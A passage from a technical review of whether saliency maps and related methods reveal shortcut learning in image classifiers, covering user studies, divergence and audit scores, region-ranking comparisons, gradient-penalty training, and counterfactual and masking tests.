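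More surprisingly, the warning made no difference to the median for people with SmoothGrad maps. The false-alarm figures suggest a reason. If maps highlight a tag about equally whether or not the model uses it, even a person who knows about the tag can't tell a good model from a bad one from them. A separate TCAV score for "tag" is easier to act on.

### Traces that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain the necessary information even if people don't notice it. Their test replaces the person with a program:

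1. Train 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without it, each from different starting weights.
2. Use 70 models of each kind to produce explanations for many images.
3. Train a second classifier to tell from an explanation alone which kind of model produced it.
4. Test this classifier on new images and on the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score.

A score of 0.5 means that the second classifier is only guessing, so it found nothing useful in the explanations. The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

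$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce exactly the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice the loss was hard to estimate reliably, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

They tested Integrated Gradients on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table also gives the scores for the least promising images, which don't contain the cue and don't show the shape that goes with it:

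| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, least promising images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, least promising images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

For 3dshapes, the program could identify a faulty model almost perfectly from heat maps of images unrelated to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used.

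They also criticise the earlier SSIM measures. In a test of known-signal detection with artificial explanations, a perfect map scored 1.00 on SSIM, but maps of pure noise still scored 0.965. The divergence scores were 0.82 and 0.51, a gap wide enough to make the failure of the noise maps obvious. The criticism is fair, but it may not apply fully to the 2022 figures. Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.00023 between two random images, so the two teams must have calculated SSIM differently, perhaps by scaling the maps in another way.

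The reply shows that the information exists, but the paper's title overstates the result by calling the cue "unknown". The second classifier learned from 140 models that someone had already labeled faulty or sound. A developer with only one model and no reason to suspect a shortcut has nothing to train such a classifier on. The shapes are also much simpler than photos of animals.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, needed only normal models for comparison, and they used real photos. They trained 12 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting point, and then measured how unusual another network's map of the same photo was:

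$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from its map to the 12 normal maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal maps}}$$

If two normal maps are typically 0.2 apart and the suspect map is 0.3 away from them, $A$ is 1.5. The researchers averaged $A$ over 50 ordinary test photos and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than those of all 12 normal networks.

They tried this on 24 unusual networks. In four of them, a number identifying the correct label had appeared in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training photos. Integrated Gradients detected all four, guided backpropagation two, and Grad-CAM only one. None of the 50 test photos contained the number, so the results support Cardozo and colleagues' claim that a shortcut can leave traces in maps of clean images.

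But someone can know that a model is unusual without knowing what is wrong with it, so Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the maps were more unusual for photos that contained the number. They measured this by AUROC, and with 40 photos of each kind, a score between 0.4 and 0.6 could be chance. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.77 and 0.85 for three of the networks, but only 0.42 for the one trained with the number on every photo. Grad-CAM scored between 0.53 and 0.55 for every network.

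One of the other networks was trained on photos in which all human faces were blurred, and no method detected it from the 50 ordinary photos. On photos of people playing the harmonica, the label the blurring hurt most, the four attribution methods separated photos with faces from ordinary photos with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.87. Researchers could therefore find a difference in the maps only if they already knew which photos to look at.

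Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easier than working with real models, which differ from one another in more than their random starting point. They consider a failure strong evidence against a method and a success only weak evidence for it.

### Newer user studies

Several user studies from 2025 and 2026 measure related skills. *VisionLogic* (2025) repeats the label-guessing procedure of Colin and colleagues, including the huskies and wolves, to compare methods that mark concepts with boxes. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tests whether maps are legible by asking 200 people which object in a photo a map points to. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learn to predict a simulated AI from heat maps on time-series charts. The maps overlap 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the chart that determines the label, so the study can test how accurate a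 map must be to help people.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how much a gradient map made them trust the model's classification. Such ratings are a poor guide to whether a map exposes faults, because a good map should lower people's trust when the model relies on a shortcut.

Two studies deal with faults more directly. *DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 people to rate written reports about a classifier on how clearly they reflected the presence or absence of gender bias. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked participants to mark the concepts that a model shouldn't use. Its instructions first explained shortcuts, using wolves in snow as the example, so these participants resemble the informed group among the 200 testers. This is a sensible way to repair a model, but it doesn't test whether people would suspect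 a shortcut on their own.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked students how the classifier worked, and counted an answer as a success if it named the snow. In their two studies, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the model was fit for sale or deployment. A person can notice that a map highlights bamboo and still recommend the model, especially if its labels look right. The students had also all studied machine learning, whereas many of the 200 testers knew little about it.

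Mistakes also helped. The husky in snow labeled "wolf" strongly suggests that the classifier uses snow, and a map that highlights the snow then confirms that suspicion. In the dog-versus-cat problem, ordinary test photos may produce no such mistakes.

A heat map can also miss a shortcut when the photo doesn't contain the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and then labelled a sheep without the patch "cow". The Grad-CAM map of that photo could not show the missing patch. The researchers found it by tracing the prediction back to influential training photos. Google PAIR's maps also often missed a watermark when it was absent. There are exceptions. One network learned to recognise cars by a white marker, and its Grad-CAM maps usually peaked in the right corner even when the marker was missing. But someone who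 had never seen the marker would see a bright spot on empty road or sky and might well take it for noise. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the textbook that reports this result, recommends such maps for finding shortcuts "only if you know to check".

Finally, the person has to recognise the cue as something that doesn't belong. This is easier with snow, bamboo or a hospital tag, because they are separate from the subject and have everyday names. It is harder with a blur, which has no outline, or fur colour, which is part of the animal's appearance. In the 2020 study, 30% of participants with gradient maps and 40% of those with SmoothGrad maps explained their rating of the normal model by saying that the map highlighted the part they expected. A map of a fur-colour model would give them the same reason to approve it.

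The fox experiment supports this. Colin and colleagues considered three explanations for why maps had helped with the wolves but not with the foxes. Scores on deletion tests did not predict which maps helped people, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. The visual complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure either. The third explanation, similarity between the highlighted regions for the two labels, did fit the results. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped, and for the foxes they looked very alike with every method. It is harder to tell how a classifier separates two labels when the maps highlight ears and a snout for both than when they highlight snow for one and grass for the other.

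## Can heat maps be used to detect or remove shortcuts systematically?

Someone who looks at heat maps one at a time can easily overlook a cue that is rare or changes position between photos. Several newer methods therefore combine hundreds of maps or compare the maps of different models. Other methods penalise a model during training when its map highlights areas outside the region a person has marked as relevant.

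Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced an early way of pooling maps, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in the paper that described the tag on the horse photos. SpRAy sorts the LRP maps of a whole dataset into clusters of similar maps, and a person then inspects each cluster, so nobody has to suspect a particular cue beforehand. But the clusters depend mainly on position. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a watermark in varying positions would probably end up in several clusters. Most later methods require more knowledge in advance.

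### Comparing region rankings across models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for testing whether a model relies on cues linked to a known attribute, such as a person's gender. In one experiment, the model labelled celebrity photos "blond" or "not blond". Its training photos showed 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women, so gender predicted hair colour almost perfectly.

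The method needs two more models. A baseline model predicts hair colour but learns from photos in which gender and hair colour are roughly balanced. A gender model learns to predict gender from the same balanced photos. The comparison has four steps:

1. Compute a map of every test photo for each of the three models, by default with Grad-CAM.
2. Divide the maps into the same regions, such as the cells of a grid, and average the importance in each region.
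3. Rank the regions within each photo, then take each region's median rank over all the photos.
4. Measure how closely the rankings of the tested model and the gender model agree, after removing what the baseline's ranking explains.

The last step is a partial correlation. If $r_{TG}$ is the correlation between the rankings of the tested model and the gender model, and $B$ stands for the baseline, then

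$$\rho = \frac{r_{TG} - r_{TB}\,r_{GB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{GB}^2)}}$$

Suppose there are only four regions:

| Region | Tested model | Gender model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mouth | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The correlations are $r_{TG} = 0.8$, $r_{TB} = 0.4$ and $r_{GB} = 0.2$, which gives $\rho \approx 0.80$. The tested model resembles the gender model in a way that the baseline doesn't explain, mainly because both rank the mouth first.

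In the experiments, the partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 for the celebrity photos. With sex as the attribute, it was between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. When Achara and colleagues added more exceptions to the training images, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays. For the celebrity photos, it fell below zero, and the regions that contributed most changed from the lower part of the face to the hair.

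A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the network's internal features. In one network, the classifier did about equally well on the biased model (AUROC 0.982) and the balanced one (0.972). A network can therefore contain information about gender without using it to classify hair colour. OSCAR was better at distinguishing the biased model from the balanced one.

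Comparing models also makes it less of a problem that maps often depend more on the image than on the model. A conspicuous object will tend to rank high for all three models, and the last step removes much of what the tested model shares with the baseline. But the method requires labels for the suspected attribute, a balanced training set and photos in which similar things are in similar places. A developer with such labels can also compare the accuracy for each group. The biased hair model classified only 21% of the photos in its worst group correctly, so OSCAR's main contribution was to suggest where the cue was.

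### Several patterns in one dataset

A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide a cue that affects only some photos. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore make the same comparison for each photo, which produces two maps. The shortcut map marks regions that contribute to the agreement between the tested model and the attribute model, and the task map does the same for the tested model and the baseline. The researchers then use the same kind of matrix factorisation as CRAFT to look for eight recurring patterns in these maps. A photo can belong partly to several groups.

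The researchers tried this on five datasets, including celebrity photos, chest X-rays and pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. In one group of celebrity photos, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical examples, although its overall accuracy was about 87%. Nine of the ten showed men, and eight showed people with blond hair.

They also estimated each group's error rate on half of the test photos and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors across the datasets. This is a sensible way to choose photos for a person to inspect, even if the maps don't show what caused the errors.

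It is less clear whether the marked regions cause the errors. The researchers covered one-eighth of each celebrity photo, either the strongest shortcut regions or the strongest task regions. With group-level maps, covering the task regions lowered one network's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. Covering the shortcut regions hardly affected accuracy, and the gap between the best and worst groups widened from 27.6 to 28.8 points. If those regions had contained the whole shortcut, covering them should have narrowed the gap. The gap did narrow for the X-rays, by up to 11.8 points, from 41.4 to 29.6.

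Achara and colleagues warn against treating the maps as causal evidence. A region can contribute to the agreement because both models rank it either higher or lower than the third model would predict. The "multiple" shortcuts in the title are different spatial patterns linked to one attribute that somebody has already named, not several unknown shortcuts.

### Scores for named parts

Hinns and Martens group pixels by what they show instead of where they are. Their Segment Attribution Tables use a segmentation program to find named parts, such as "eyes" or "mane", and average the map's values $a_i$ over each part $S_k$:

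$$\text{score}_k = \left|\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} a_i\right|$$

Unlike the measure in *Feature salience*, this one takes the absolute value after averaging, so positive and negative values within a part cancel out. This reduces noise but can also hide a contrast, as in the three-pixel photo.

Hinns and Martens used heat maps to rank 12 parts in 100 photos of chihuahuas by their importance to a standard ImageNet network. ChatGPT proposed the parts, and the researchers edited the list. The most important parts all belonged to the face, with the eyes first. Hinns and Martens call this "quite logical", but combining the maps can't correct an error they all share. If a method highlights eyes because they have sharp edges, it will do so in all 100 photos. The researchers had to enlarge each part by two pixels because importance in the maps tended to be highest at the edges of the parts.

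Their watermark experiment is better evidence because it compares models. They placed watermarks in random corners of some zebra photos and trained several networks to tell zebras from horses, with a different share of watermarked zebras each time. They then made heat maps for every network on the same test photos, all watermarked. The watermark clearly stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra training photos had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 25%, so the maps revealed the problem earlier. At the extreme, a network labelled every watermarked test photo correctly but called every unmarked animal a horse.

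The averaging rule matters when a cue is rare. In one table, the watermark has an average score of 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051. If only a fifth of the photos had a watermark and the others counted as zero, its average would be 0.0027, well below the mane's. Averaging only over photos that contain the part can avoid this. But somebody still has to name the part, and in this experiment the researchers had replaced "neck" with "watermark" on their list.

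Hide and Seek, the masking method of Tokas and colleagues, also starts from names but doesn't use heat maps of the classifier. A vision-language model finds the 50 photos that best match a concept and selects the patches that show it, usually about 7% of the photo. The program tries up to seven ways of hiding them, including blur, black, white and reversed hues, and keeps the one that removes the concept best according to the vision-language model. The score for a concept $c$ is

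$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{s_c}\cdot\frac{1}{50}\sum_{n=1}^{50}\big[P(x_n) - P(x_n \text{ with } c \text{ hidden})\big]$$

where $P$ is the classifier's probability for the chosen label and $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the 50 differences. Dividing by $s_c$ lowers the scores of noisy concepts, but also of concepts whose effect really does vary. A concept that changes the probability by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, scores 2. One with an average effect of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.30 scores only 1.

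Tokas and colleagues made reference scores for celebrity photos by blacking out annotated parts of the face, then compared the Hide and Seek scores with them. The rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62 for three networks, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. For photos of everyday objects and scenes, the correlation for Hide and Seek was only 0.26 to 0.34. The comparison favours Hide and Seek because the reference scores were also made by hiding parts of the image. The researchers acknowledge this concern and try to address it with an additional experiment. Overall, automatic masking agrees moderately well with more careful masking.

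### Tracing a decision to training photos

A developer who has no name for the cue can look for it in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* first measures how strongly each training photo influenced a decision. For a test photo $t$ and a training photo $u$, it compares the gradients of their losses with respect to the network's weights $\theta$:

$$S(u,t) = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(u)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(t)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(u)\|\;\|\nabla_\theta L(t)\|}$$

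A small training step on $u$ would also improve the prediction for $t$ if $S$ is positive, and worsen it if $S$ is negative. The method then calculates how $S$ would change if each pixel of the training photo changed slightly, which gives a heat map of that photo. The researchers found the red patch on the sheep this way.

They tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of small photos. For each pair, they kept the 20% of the training photo's pixels that the map marked as most influential, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test photo fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. So the pixels the maps highlighted mattered for learning, at least over a single step.

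The method requires the training photos and access to the network's weights. It also works best with a test photo that the model gets wrong, which a developer may not have if all the test photos contain the shortcut.

### Would these methods find a fur-colour shortcut?

OSCAR could separate gender cues from hair colour because they were in different parts of the picture, even though both were on the head. But a dog's fur colour and face shape appear in the same part of the picture. If a fur-colour model and the balanced dog-and-cat baseline both rank the head first and the background last, removing the baseline's ranking also removes most of the evidence for the shortcut. Some evidence might remain on the body, since a flank shows plenty of colour but little shape.

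| Method | What the developer needs | Likely result for fur colour on the face |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR and shortcut groups | Fur-colour labels, balanced training photos and roughly aligned test photos | No clear signal if colour and shape make the same regions important |
| Segment Attribution Tables | A list of body parts | The head ranks high, as it would for a sound model |
| Training feature attribution | The training photos, the network's weights and preferably a revealing mistake | The map highlights the head, but the influential photos may have the same fur colour |
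| Hide and Seek | The name of the concept, such as "white fur" | The score may respond, but hiding the fur can also hide its texture and outline |

Training feature attribution has an advantage here because it shows whole training photos as well as maps. If a classifier labels a white cat "dog", and the training photos that most influenced that label are nearly all of white dogs, a person might suspect that the classifier relies on colour. But those photos could also be influential because the dogs' pose or background is similar to the cat's.

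Hide and Seek seems to offer a more precise test, because reversing a region's hue leaves its shape and texture intact. However, white, grey and black fur have almost no hue, so this edit would barely change them. The other ways of hiding a patch alter more than its colour. Tokas and colleagues also exclude concepts, such as lighting, that have no particular location.

### Penalising the map during training

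If a developer knows which region should matter, training can include a penalty for importance anywhere else. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, introduced the best-known version. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) gives the penalty in a form equivalent to

$$\lambda\sum_i\left(M_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log P_k\right)^2$$

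The mask $M_i$ is 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training adds the penalty to the ordinary loss, so the network has to get the labels right while keeping its gradients small where the mask is 1. Ross and colleagues found that this could produce rules that generalised even when several rules fit the training data.

A small gradient doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the area, though. With two labels, if $P$ is the probability of "dog" and $D$ is the dog logit minus the cat logit, the expression inside the brackets becomes

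$$M_i\,(1 - 2P)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i}$$

The penalty is zero at $P = 0.5$, however strongly the model responds to the forbidden pixel, so it acts mainly on confident predictions. Like any gradient-based method, it can also miss a watermark if the model's response has levelled off.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether such training works and whether better maps go with better predictions on new data. They began with synthetic images containing one or two crosses. Each training image also had a small box in one of the bottom corners, and the choice of corner indicated the correct answer. In the test images, the corners were swapped. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on the box and had an AUROC of about 0 on the test images. The alternative training methods prevented this, although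 training was unstable with the two that penalised gradients. Models whose maps agreed better with the crosses also tended to make better predictions.

The researchers trained one model on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the marked region, so none of its training images contained an intact box. It labelled the reversed images well, but its average map did not move away from the box as the maps from the other alternatives did.

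The researchers then used two sets of real X-rays. In the first, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital network's collection, and in the test data the link was reversed. The mask covered the edges of the image. In the second, the direction from which the X-ray was taken predicted pneumonia in the same way, and experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. Ten training runs per method gave these averages. Overlap is the area shared by the expert region and the map's strongest pixels, divided by their combined area:

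| Training method | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

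ActDiff and adversarial training both encourage the network to form the same internal features whether or not the area outside the region is shuffled. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so it avoids the problem at $P = 0.5$.

For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best maps but did no better than guessing. Shuffling the pixels raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.56 but made the maps worse. Across all runs, Viviano and colleagues found no positive link between map quality and performance on the real X-rays. Some methods also hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On balanced pneumonia data, ordinary training scored 0.76 and ActDiff scored 0.60.

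Their explanation is that the cause of poor generalisation may not have a distinct location. X-rays from two hospitals or two directions differ across much of the image, including the part a doctor would examine, so a mask can't separate the shortcut from the disease. Similarly, a mask that restricts a dog classifier to the head would still let it use the head's colour. The gradient maps may also have been poor descriptions of what the models used. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but either one is a problem for judging a model by its map.

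### Newer attempts at removal

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, accept that ordinary saliency is a poor signal to optimise. Their method tries to make the signal more reliable by also training the explanation to be robust. They report 20% fewer test misclassifications than the best earlier methods.

*Where Not to Learn* (2026) tests whether a network may learn to satisfy only the map method used in training. Maps made with other methods also agreed better with the marked regions. The paper also compares the trained models with models that used the same masks but no map penalty, including some trained with backgrounds swapped between photos. Access to the masks did not fully account for the gains in accuracy. However, the paper states that agreement between maps and masks doesn't prove what a model relies on.

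*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) is the most direct recent comparison. It tests several training objectives on photos with shortcuts that are absent at test time. The clearest gains came from an objective that uses the marked regions to create altered training photos. This objective worked best for added patches and for backgrounds strongly tied to the label, where the alteration can suppress the shortcut without removing the object. Objectives that constrain the maps gave smaller and less consistent gains, and the benefits of different objectives did not simply add up when they were combined. In the pneumonia results, the three methods that used altered images likewise did better than the two that penalised gradients.

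Maps can also guide a repair without retraining. Achara and colleagues used OSCAR's region scores to reduce the influence of gender-related regions inside the hair-colour network and strengthen the task-related ones. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. In a second network it rose from 17.2% to 38.0%, but on chest X-rays the changes were small, and one network got slightly worse. When they randomly shifted the region scores, the first network's worst-group accuracy was about 21% on average, so the improvement depended on where the scores were placed. They chose the strength of the correction using photos with known hair colour and gender, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have.

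### If the maps are only weakly tied to the model

If a map mostly reflects what stands out in a photo, averaging 100 maps gives a more precise measure of what stands out. The chihuahua ranking has this weakness because it describes a single model. The zebra experiment is sounder because the photos stayed the same while the training changed. Two networks can still differ by chance, so a developer should train each version several times before attributing a difference to the shortcut.

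Results based on the classifier's outputs are more reliable. The hair-colour network improved when the researchers changed the influence of certain regions, regardless of how the maps are interpreted. The shortcut groups helped to find errors, and a Hide and Seek score records how the output changed when a patch was removed. Any conclusion about the cause still depends on what else each change affected.

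If a network was trained with a penalty on its heat maps, a map that falls on the face is especially weak evidence that the network uses the face, because training rewarded the network for producing such maps. To test whether the network still relies on the shortcut, the developer has to measure its accuracy on photos where the shortcut is absent or reversed.

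## Which tests show what a classifier relies on?

A developer can test whether a classifier relies on a cue by changing the cue and seeing whether the output changes. The simplest version requires only test photos in which the cue and the correct label don't always go together, with no image editing.

### An audit with four groups of photos

Suppose a developer trains two cat-and-dog classifiers on photos in which 95% of the dogs have light fur and 95% of the cats have dark fur. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) On test photos with the same mix of colours, Model 1 labels 95.4% correctly and Model 2 labels 93.5% correctly. Both models' heat maps highlight the animal's face, whatever its species or colour.

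The developer then tests both models on 200 photos of each combination of species and colour:

| Group | Model 1: correct | Model 2: correct | Model 1: labelled "dog" | Model 2: labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light dogs | 96% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Dark dogs | 94% | 38% | 94% | 38% |
| Light cats | 93% | 35% | 7% | 65% |
| Dark cats | 95% | 96% | 5% | 4% |

If $D$ is the share of a group that a model labels "dog", the effect of colour is the average difference between light and dark animals of the same species:

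$$\text{colour effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(D_{\text{light dogs}} - D_{\text{dark dogs}}) + (D_{\text{light cats}} - D_{\text{dark cats}})\big]$$

The effect of fur colour is 2 percentage points for Model 1 and 60 for Model 2. The same calculation for dogs and cats of the same colour gives a species effect of 89 points for Model 1 and 33 for Model 2. Model 2 therefore depends mostly on fur colour, which has almost no effect on Model 1. The heat maps fell on the face in all four groups, so they couldn't distinguish the two models.

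The species effect includes everything that distinguishes a light dog from a light cat. In close-up photos, the difference is probably mostly shape, but a model that used fur texture would produce the same pattern as Model 1.

Researchers often report only the accuracy in the worst group. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) groups images by every combination of label and suspected cues, and takes the lowest accuracy among the groups. Here that would be 93% for Model 1 and 35% for Model 2. But the lowest accuracy alone doesn't identify the cue. A model that labelled 98% of dogs and 70% of cats correctly, whatever their colour, would have a worst-group accuracy of 70% and a colour effect of zero.

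The groups also need enough photos. With 200 photos, the standard error of Model 2's 38% is about 3 points, but with 20 photos it would be 11 points. The light cats and dark dogs are the hardest to find because they were rare in the original data.

The comparison is also between different animals, which may differ in more than colour. For example, the light cats might more often be long-haired or outdoors. A developer can check this by changing the colour of the same animal, as Penzel and Denzler did when they darkened a dog's fur step by step.

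### Removing shape, texture or colour

Other edits can help separate shape from texture. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks tended to choose the label that matched the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such a conflict shows which cue a network prefers, but not how much it needs that cue in an ordinary photo. The preferred cue may simply be the more conspicuous one. The texture in these pictures also covered the background, so there was more of it than of the shape.

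Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time in photos of 16 kinds of things. To disrupt shape, they cut each photo into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A grid of 3 by 3 pieces mainly breaks up the overall outline, and a grid of 6 by 6 also breaks up smaller parts. They smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture and turned the photos grey to remove colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

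| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Small-scale shape mattered most in every row. The two ResNet50 networks have the same design, so their different results come from training. Developers therefore have good reason to audit the particular model they plan to use, even if someone has audited another with the same design.

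The small effect of removing colour is only weak evidence against a fur-colour shortcut, because light and dark fur still differ in a grey photo. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that no edit isolates a property completely. For example, shuffling adds straight edges between the pieces, and a network may respond to those.

### Noise on the animal or on the background

A different kind of edit tests whether a network depends more on the object or on its surroundings. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built a dataset for this called RIVAL10, with about 26,000 photos in ten classes, including cats and dogs. Paid workers outlined the object in each photo and any of 18 attributes it had, such as floppy ears or a long snout.

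The researchers added random noise $n$ to either the object or the background. If the mask $m$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the two altered photos are

$$x_{\text{object}} = x + n \odot m, \qquad x_{\text{background}} = x + n \odot (1 - m)$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. They used seven strengths of noise and ten random repetitions on about 5,000 test photos, which makes 350,000 trials per network. Let $a_o$ be the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_b$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar{a}$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

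$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_b - a_o}{2\min(\bar{a},\ 1 - \bar{a})}$$

If noise on the object lowers accuracy to 60% and noise on the background lowers it to 80%, the average is 70% and the RFS is $0.2/0.6 = 0.33$. The denominator is the largest gap possible with that average, so RFS can be used to compare networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. A negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

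All the networks scored above 90% on clean photos, but their RFS varied widely. Among the ResNets, those with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, had the lowest RFS. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easily misled. For ships, networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background than on the ship itself. The paper is inconsistent about the other sensitive class, which is birds in a figure caption and cats in the main text.

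Moayeri and colleagues also measured how well Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the outlined objects. On average, the overlap was similar for all the networks, even though their RFS differed greatly. Comparing the networks by overlap would not have revealed those differences.

The maps were still useful for finding suspicious photos. When the researchers sorted photos by how little the map favoured the object, they found ship photos where the map highlighted water and bird photos where it highlighted twigs or feeders. The noise test alone would have shown that the background mattered, but not which part of it.

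Noise is an imperfect test because it removes fine texture before it hides large shapes, and it may disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with the altered region. The researchers also greyed out the backgrounds completely. Adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy, so at least that result doesn't depend on the noise.

### When a few pixels are enough

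An auditor can also look for the smallest part of a photo that is enough for the label. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, call a set of pixels $S$ a sufficient input subset if the network is still confident when all the other pixels have a neutral value:

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of the label and $\tau$ is a threshold, such as 0.99. The search starts with the whole photo and removes the pixels that matter least, as long as the probability stays above the threshold.

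For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos of animals and vehicles, the remaining pixels looked like random specks. One network labelled 95.2% of the full photos correctly and 94.8% of the photos with only 5% of their pixels, about 50 pixels each. Four people who tried the same task with 5% of the pixels were right 19.2% of the time. On larger ImageNet photos, a network needed an average of about 9% of the pixels to be 90% confident, and many of those pixels were near the edges of the photo. The pixels it needed for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

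Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network assigns a label with high confidence based on pixels in which people see nothing meaningful. Other networks seem able to use these patterns too, since new networks trained only on the 5% subsets labelled about 95% of similar subsets correctly, compared with 51% when the pixels were chosen at random. However, the search chose pixels that supported the first network's label, so their positions may themselves have helped to reveal the label.

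A network given the whole photo may also use pixels outside the sufficient subset that a search finds. A photo can contain many such subsets, and which one is found depends on the search. Carter and colleagues used two search methods on CIFAR-10 and found valid subsets in different places. For one network, the pixels gathered along the bottom edge because of how the program broke ties. Another network of the same design, trained separately, labelled only 25.8% of the first network's subsets correctly.

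If a classifier labels a cropped dog's face "dog", the face is enough for that label, but the lawn in the background might be enough too. If the label stays the same when the face is hidden, the face isn't necessary in that photo, but the classifier might still respond to it. An auditor needs to run both tests on the background as well as the face.

### A watermark on an apple and a cage for a shark

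Most of the tests so far require somebody to choose a cue to change. The search for sufficient pixels doesn't, but people often can't make sense of the pixels it keeps. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, let the network's own probabilities guide the change. Starting from a photo $x_0$, their program looks for a nearby image that the network labels $k$ as confidently as possible:

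$$\max_{x}\ \log P_k(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5} \leq \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the total change small. The exponent is 1.5 because with an exponent of 1, the program changed a few pixels to extreme colours, and with 2, it made changes all over the photo. Cohen and colleagues edited faces for a similar purpose, but they used an autoencoder to keep the results realistic. Boreiko and colleagues change the pixels directly, which works only with adversarially trained networks. For an ordinary network, the program finds tiny changes that look meaningless but still reverse the label.

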